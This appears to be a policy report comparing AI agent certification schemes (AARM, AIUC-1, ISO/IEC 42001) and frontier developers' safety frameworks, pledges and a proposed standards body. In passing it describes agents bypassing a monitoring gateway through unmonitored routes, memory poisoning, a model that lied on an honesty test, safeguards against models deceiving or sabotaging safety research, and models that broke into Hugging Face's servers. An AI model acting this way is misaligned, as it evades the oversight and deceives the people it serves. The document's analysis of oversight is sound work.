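The hospital can also repeat the most important test itself. It could forbid an agent to email anyone outside the organisation, tell the agent to send such an email from a test account, and check whether the message arrives. It should then tell the agent to send the same message by another route, such as a command typed directly into the operating system. An engineer could probably run both tests in an afternoon, and the results would apply to the hospital's own settings, which no certificate covers.

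### How independent the reviewers are

Errico describes Conformant status as "independently verified", a phrase Airia also used. The phrase is defensible in a narrow sense, because the applicant does not control the working group. It is less clear whether the group is impartial. Applicants must take an active part in the AARM community, and the Cloud Security Alliance welcomes technology providers as members of the group, so a company's competitors or business partners could help judge its application. AARM's *Conformance Requirements* do not say when a reviewer must step aside.

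Errico has an obvious interest in AARM's success, which depends on having conformant products. The first three companies also qualified while the programme still belonged to Errico's employer, Vanta, before the Alliance took it over. Elsewhere on its website, AARM uses the more accurate phrase "community-verified".

AARM requires applicants to have a security certification such as SOC 2. This may bring business to Vanta, which helps companies get certified, but applicants can use one of its dozens of competitors, and many security vendors already need a SOC 2 report to win large customers. A more practical problem for buyers is that a company's SOC 2 audit might not cover the product it submits to AARM.

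Errico has good answers to some of these objections. The requirements and tests are public, so a doubtful customer can repeat the tests. The Cloud Security Alliance now runs the programme, and Errico is only one of four co-chairs. Errico also reports that vendors who thought they were close to conformance ended up with honest lists of gaps. He accepts that the label would be "worthless" if it rested on self-attestation. The stated aim is for Conformant status to carry the weight of an audit run by the Alliance, which implies that in April it did not yet do so.

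Cloud Security Alliance's *AARM* (2026), published when the Alliance took over the specification, describes it as a work in progress and advises against overstating its maturity. On the same day, Errico called Conformant status a bar that "enterprise buyers can actually procure against".

Chris Hughes, another co-chair, argues in Resilient Cyber that AARM makes compliance "measurable rather than self-attested". The tests make compliance measurable, but the applicant still measures its own. Hughes also cites research in which AI agents complied with policy 48 per cent of the time by themselves and 93 per cent when a separate program checked their actions. This supports the idea behind AARM but is not evidence about any of the Conformant products.

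### Comparing the announcement with the review

Airia announced that conformance "certifies" that its gateway intercepts every agent-initiated action before it takes effect. It also said it could "prove conformance, not just claim it". The review shows only that the working group accepted Airia's evidence for the product as it stood at the time.

The gateway can check only the requests that pass through it, so whether it intercepts every action depends on how each customer sets it up. The Cloud Security Alliance's full specification lists several routes this design does not cover, including direct web requests, raw database connections and access to local files. If a hospital gives its agent one of these routes, the agent can act without the gateway detecting it.

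Airia also points out that auditors can verify its signed records. But an action that bypassed the gateway would leave no record, so an auditor could find every signature valid and still miss it.

The announcement does not specify the product version or whether Airia met all nine requirements or only the six compulsory ones. A formal declaration under ISO/IEC 17050 would have to be more precise, and a buyer could reasonably ask Airia for the missing details.

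AARM's texts also differ on how much protection conformance implies. In the short version of the specification, Errico writes that a conformant product must address 11 kinds of attack. According to the full version, AARM deals only partly with three of them, such as malicious instructions that spread from one agent to another, and cannot fully prevent a fourth, in which an attacker plants false information in an agent's long-term memory. A vendor could therefore give customers too much confidence even by quoting the short version accurately.

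### AIUC-1 and the insurer behind it

AARM covers the software that controls an agent, while AIUC-1, launched in 2025, covers the agent itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents, owns AIUC-1. The standard has more than 50 controls, on subjects including security, reliability and effects on society. The security specialist Lenny Zeltser explains it in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*.

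The vendor decides which agent to certify and chooses an auditor accredited by AIUC. The auditor collects evidence and writes a report, while AIUC runs technical tests on the agent and issues the certificate. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter until the next annual audit.

AIUC-1 includes a test by someone outside the vendor, which AARM's published procedure lacks. Its quarterly retests suit software that changes often. But the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer has to ask separately for the latest test results.

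AIUC-1 also gives vendors a lot of freedom over scope, because it does not define "AI agent". A supplier that sells one agent for booking appointments and another for suggesting drug doses could certify only the first. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered, and warns that vendors can satisfy some of the controls on safety and society with documents alone.

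AIUC writes the requirements, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. The most serious criticism concerns this combination of roles, which Zack Korman argues creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser likens the scheme to the credit-rating business, in which the issuer of a bond pays for its rating. This gave agencies a reason to be generous and helped to push ratings too high in the years before the 2008 crash.

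AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would bear losses on certified agents directly. A rating agency did not have to cover investors' losses when a bond it had rated highly defaulted. An insurer that pays for its own mistakes has an incentive similar to the accuracy bonus for auditors in the Gujarat experiment.

The strength of the incentive depends on how much of the risk AIUC keeps. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a weak agent is 4 percentage points more likely than a sound one to cause an insured loss of $1 million in a year. If AIUC certifies the weak agent and charges the normal premium, the mistake costs AIUC $40,000 on average. If it earns $25,000 from the certificate, it is $15,000 worse off than if it had refused. But insurers often pass part of their risk to other insurers. If others bear 80 per cent of the loss,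 the mistake costs AIUC only $8,000, and it gains $17,000 by being lenient.

The incentive disappears if a certified vendor buys no insurance. It also does not extend to harm that never leads to a claim, such as when an agent leaks a patient's records and the patient never finds out. The founders' argument is good for large, visible losses that AIUC insures and whose risk it keeps. Buyers could judge the argument much better if AIUC published the share of risk it keeps and the claims it has paid on certified agents.

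### ISO/IEC 42001 and STAR for AI

ISO/IEC 42001 has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. International committees wrote it, and accredited certification bodies audit companies against it, so no single firm holds as many roles as AIUC does. But it covers how a company manages AI, including its policies and responsibilities, rather than how a particular agent behaves. A supplier could therefore give a hospital a genuine certificate even if nobody outside the company had tested its agent.

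Zeltser recommends looking for both ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the organisation, and AIUC-1, which covers the agent. This is sensible if a buyer can insist on both, but a second certificate does not remove the conflicts of interest in AIUC-1. Two certificates also cost more than one, and large suppliers can afford this more easily than small ones.

The Cloud Security Alliance has extended its STAR programme to AI as STAR for AI. In April 2026 it announced an addition on catastrophic risks, including loss of human oversight and uncontrolled AI behaviour, with support from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. According to the Alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), the work concentrates on what people can test in production. AARM largely leaves aside such risks from the AI model itself, so the addition could fill a gap. The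 rollout runs from June 2026 to December 2027, and it is too early to know whether the tests will be demanding.

### Matching a product to OWASP's list

A vendor can avoid any outside review by matching its product's features to a well-known list of risks. Microsoft, for example, claims that its Agent Governance Toolkit addresses all ten of OWASP's agent risks. Hughes has similarly matched AARM's requirements to OWASP's risks, and AIUC-1's controls also correspond to the list.

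The makers of working software, written specifications and certification schemes can all claim to cover the same list because it describes what can go wrong without setting how often a product must prevent it. A product that stops 99 per cent of attempts to hijack an agent and one that stops 20 per cent could both "address" hijacking. According to NIST, a standard has to specify the criteria for conformance before anyone can test for it.

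Such a mapping still helps an engineer who wants to know which feature deals with which danger. But a purchasing officer who sees only "10 out of 10" will probably mistake it for a test score.

### What the makers of agents disclose

These programmes are entering a market where buyers have had very little information for judging products. The AI Agent Index, a research project led from the University of Cambridge, examined 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with developers up to the end of 2025. The results appear in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

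| What the researchers looked for | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A safety and evaluation document about the agent itself | 4 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| Any data from third-party tests | 7 |
| Known security incidents or concerns | 5 |

The four agents with their own safety documents were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Leon Staufer, who led the work, said that many developers focus on the underlying language model and disclose little about the agent they build on it. This matters because an agent's tools and memory can create dangers that the model alone does not have, such as the ability to buy something with the user's credit card.

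Disclosure was not much better for the most autonomous agents. The researchers judged that 13 agents operated at the highest levels of autonomy, and only four of those had a published safety evaluation of the agent. Developers left 64 per cent of the safety questions unanswered for agents that browse the web on a user's behalf, compared with 43 per cent for chat agents.

A company may run thorough tests and keep the results private, so the index measures openness rather than safety. It is also nearly a year old and covers only developers worth more than $1 billion, so it may not represent smaller firms. But buyers cannot compare private test results, and these companies could easily afford to publish more. If AARM required applicants to publish their gap lists, a small start-up would have to disclose more about its weaknesses than most of these developers did.

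The table sets out who holds each role in the arrangements that buyers are most likely to meet.

| Claim | Who writes the requirements | Who tests | Who pays | Who can withdraw the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AARM Aligned | AARM working group | Nobody | No fee in the published steps | The working group, which runs the registry |
| AARM Conformant | AARM working group | The vendor; the working group reviews the evidence | The vendor pays for its own tests and security certification | The working group, though its published steps include no procedure for withdrawal |
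| AIUC-1 | AIUC | AIUC runs technical tests; an auditor chosen by the vendor reviews evidence | The vendor | AIUC |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | International committees | An accredited certification body audits the company's management of AI | The company seeking the certificate | The certification body |
| Microsoft's OWASP mapping | OWASP wrote the list of risks; Microsoft decides what counts as addressing them | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft, unless a regulator challenges the claim as deceptive |

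## Frontier AI developers' own safety rules and their planned standards body

The specifications for AI agents leave the language model inside the agent to the company that trained it. The companies that train the most capable models, known as frontier developers, have written safety frameworks, which are their own rules for those models.

A developer first chooses which dangers its framework will cover, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. For each danger, it describes a threshold, the level of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. It then tests its new models, judges whether any has crossed a threshold, and decides whether the safeguards are good enough for release. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* compares the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group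 that has accused all four companies of evading, ignoring or weakening their own rules.

The developer does all of these jobs itself and can also amend the text. When Entrust decided for itself that a certificate rule was harmless to break, browser makers stopped trusting its new certificates. No third party has comparable control over a frontier developer's access to its customers.

As Gallagher accepts, there was a reasonable case for this arrangement. The developers understood their systems best, and legislators could not keep pace with them. A published framework also lets outsiders check whether a developer follows it. In August 2025 xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 per cent of the time. Outsiders could see that this was above the limit, but xAI replied that the limit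 did not apply to a model designed for coding.

### Whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed more safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs software, in February 2026. The model's safety report, *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, describes the launch as the first that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI applied the label as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

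The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI then failed to do what the label required, and so violated California's SB 53, which makes large developers follow the frameworks they publish. According to Fortune (2026), the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

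OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misinterpreted the framework, but it also called the wording "ambiguous". OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model has both High cybersecurity ability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work by itself for long periods.

Under the Midas Project's reading, but not OpenAI's, a model that is good at hacking needs the safeguards even if it has not been shown to work alone for long. Gallagher adds that OpenAI says it has no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. Uncertainty about a model's autonomy can therefore exempt it from the safeguards under OpenAI's reading, which is strange given that OpenAI had just applied the High label because it was unsure.

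The Midas Project has the better argument, because OpenAI wrote the rule and could have clarified it before the release. Two commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was unambiguous, though an ambiguous text would make the Midas Project's case harder to win in court. In OpenAI's favour, its safety report explained its interpretation and acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Holding a developer to every consequence of a cautious label also gives other developers a reason not to apply one.

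Even if OpenAI lost in court, it would pay little, since SB 53 limits the penalty to $1 million per violation. Gallagher reports annual revenue of roughly $20 billion for Anthropic at the time, and a company with that revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

A similar dispute arose in July 2026 over the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's servers. Fortune (2026) quoted Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode AI, who thought one of the models had probably met the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, at which OpenAI must have certain safeguards in place before it continues development. Again, no independent body could decide who was right.

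### Changing the rules

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if a model crossed a threshold and the required safeguards were not ready. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, argued that the company could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

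Kaplan's point has some merit, because if one developer stops and its rivals don't, the public gets little protection and the most cautious company loses influence. But customers and legislators had treated the promise to pause as the policy's main strength, and Anthropic could withdraw it without anyone else's consent.

Gallagher also objects that Anthropic wrote a separate and much thinner document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy SB 53. The framework is legally binding, unlike Anthropic's more detailed policy, but it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. An auditor who checked Anthropic against the framework would probably pass the company, much as auditors passed the chemical companies' management systems.

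These frameworks show little sign of definitional lock-in, since a developer can rewrite an inconvenient threshold in weeks. The practice of letting developers write their own frameworks may be harder to change. California, New York and the EU have all built rules around it, so a legislator who wants a common minimum now has to replace an existing system.

### The White House accord and the Dumfries House Principles

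Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities on 29 September 2026, after a meeting with President Trump. Some reports list xAI under its parent company, SpaceX. Trump called the commitment "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it.

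The accord had four points but no dates. In December the companies agreed on deadlines with the White House's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out those deadlines.

| Commitment | Deadline |
|---|---|
| An internal team that monitors model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| An outside auditor who assesses whether the company's controls work | Hire by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the audit |
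| Technical controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An independent board committee that reviews compliance | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The auditors may therefore be in place a month before the standards they are supposed to check, which each company will write for itself. The accord's controls must also monitor "critical areas", which the parties have not fully defined, according to ITHome's *White House Super Intelligence Task Force Meets Six Companies* (2026), a Chinese report on the December meeting.

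Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also notes that the accord does not specify who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and receive a favourable report. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would gain if developers had to use accredited auditors. The criticism still holds, because the Gujarat experiment showed how unreliable audits can be when the audited company chooses and pays the auditor.

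The accord could still do some good. A board committee that receives a bad audit report can no longer say it did not know about the problem. A company that falsely claims in public to have passed an audit may be breaking the law against deceptive business practices. But LaCasse notes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses a deadline.

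LaCasse also describes the Dumfries House Principles, which developers signed in Britain in early December after a meeting that King Charles had called at Dumfries House in Scotland. The signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, but the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that holds conferences on British-American relations, drafted the text. One of the ten principles is a promise to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design".

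Having an outsider draft the principles removes one conflict of interest. But they aren't a standard, because nobody has defined a test that a model could fail, and it is unclear whether they bind the signatories. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, could help supply such tests. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute offered to develop best practice with the industry and said it was not seeking to mandate requirements.

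### Assessors inside the companies

Some developers have called for outside evaluators to work inside the company. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to give outside teams "employee-like access" so they could verify safety commitments (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*).

Evaluators with that access could check what a published framework does not reveal, such as whether staff ran every promised test. But a developer that grants access voluntarily can also decide what evaluators see. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published in July, companies granted access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. Evaluators may therefore hesitate to report an embarrassing result, because the company could refuse them access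 to its next model.

Rubio-Licht also reports that Elon Musk has proposed that developers, including some leading Chinese ones, test one another's models before release. Rivals have a commercial motive to look for faults, as Sectigo did at eMudhra, but a developer may not want to show a competitor its unreleased model.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan US House proposal that OpenAI supports, would require frontier developers to admit embedded evaluators. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Rubio-Licht that evaluators cannot change a company's behaviour by themselves. She said they also need agreed measurements, a way to tell affected outsiders about failed checks, and a rule requiring companies to fix what the evaluators find.

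### From Hassabis's essay to a private authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a common testing body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Developers would submit new models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities, according to a summary by the Council on Foreign Relations. Benchmarks would determine which models counted as frontier. Start-ups and universities whose models fell below that level would not have to take part, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*.

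The scheme would be voluntary at first. SiliconANGLE reports that once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before it could be deployed in the United States. Hassabis expected most of the money to come from the industry, because the body would need to pay for scarce experts and large amounts of computing power.

Hassabis modeled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Within days the Trump administration was considering a similar watchdog for AI, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The SEC would have overseen that watchdog too.

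That plan stalled. The Information, a technology news site, reported that a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration, according to Stan (2026), *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had reportedly advised Trump against an industry standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

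Google, OpenAI and Anthropic decided to go ahead with a standards body without the government. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on it. By late September they had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or in early 2027. It would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, but nobody has said how it would enforce those standards.

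The last of these powers could fill the gap that Desai found in the White House accord. But three of the companies that need auditors would then control the body that decides who may audit them. The signatories' deadline for hiring an auditor will also probably pass before the authority exists.

### Where the comparison with FINRA fails

| | FINRA | Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as reported |
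|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Member firms | Probably the developers |
| Who controls the board | Public governors outnumber industry representatives | Not announced; Hassabis proposed independent experts and people from the open-source community alongside the industry |
| Who has to join | By law, nearly every broker that deals with the public | Nobody |
| Who supervises it | The SEC, which must approve most rule changes | No government body |
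| What it can do to a member | Fine, suspend or expel it, subject to SEC review | Not announced |

The comparison with FINRA holds in that both bodies rely on industry money and on specialists who understand the business. FINRA also licenses securities professionals, which is somewhat like certifying auditors.

The comparison with FINRA fails because membership in the new authority would not be compulsory. A broker who dislikes FINRA's rules cannot leave and keep serving the public, but Meta could ignore the new authority. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already publish frameworks and test their models, so a body that covers only them would do little to raise minimum safety standards. Outsiders know least about the models of the developers most likely to stay out.

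The new authority would also have no public regulator above it. The SEC can reject a FINRA rule that favours large brokers over small ones, and it hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished. According to Fortune (2026), the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal power to delegate authority to self-regulatory bodies and oversee them. Congress would probably have to pass a law to recreate that relationship for AI.

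Supervision also affects antitrust liability. In 1975 the US Supreme Court held that the SEC's oversight protected FINRA's predecessor from an antitrust case. Without a comparable supervisor, three competitors that agree to keep a fourth company's model off the market could lose an antitrust case, as the steel manufacturers who packed the electrical code meeting did.

Expulsion has little effect without the other two powers. A broker expelled from FINRA generally loses the right to deal with the public, while a developer expelled from the new authority could keep selling its models. Even FINRA's power depends on the SEC. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the decision.

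Private companies could supply some of the missing enforcement. Cloud providers might refuse to host models that had not passed the authority's tests, and insurers might charge more to cover them, much as the nuclear industry's mutual insurer requires operators to join the industry's institute. But Google is both a major cloud provider and a founder of the authority, so if it refused to host a rival's model, the rival would have good reason to suspect that Google had motives besides safety.

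### Who should write the tests

Hassabis's original proposal was popular within the industry, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella were among those who praised it (Peers, *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*). That proposal was for a body that worked with the government, so their praise may not extend to the private version. Amodei wanted a stronger body, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a dangerous model from the first day (Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares the two plans).

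Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes his post about the rules: "The dispute is over who writes them." Cohere competes with these companies. Hassabis's exemption for less capable models partly addresses the complaint, but the authority would presumably decide which models are exempt. If Cohere built a model good enough to threaten its rivals, it might have to pass tests those rivals had approved.

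Free-market commentators prefer private rules to a federal agency. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, calls the White House accord "in many ways a positive step" but notes that it leaves questions unanswered. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) argues for independent standards and audits instead of a regulator that the White House controls.

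Recent events support the worry about political control. Officials at the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it by September. Developers and their customers can hardly judge whether the tests are fair without seeing the framework.

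Such problems are a reason to protect a public overseer from the White House, but they don't show that developers should supervise themselves. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Bill Gates has also said self-regulation is not enough.

Gallagher suggests an arrangement used in accounting, where a non-profit board of specialists writes the rules for American companies' accounts and the SEC oversees the board. Companies contribute their knowledge but do not write the rules for their own audits.

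The Council on Foreign Relations article, whose authors include former AI officials from the National Security Agency and NIST, proposes separating the funding as well. Developers could pay for shared testing equipment, but only neutral funders would pay for defining "safe" and "tested". This would reduce the kind of conflict of interest that helped inflate credit ratings before 2008. It would not solve the measurement problem, because a model can change after testing and researchers have no settled method for assessing frontier models. Even with an independent referee in February, OpenAI and the Midas Project might still have lacked a reliable test of whether GPT-5.3-Codex could work alone.
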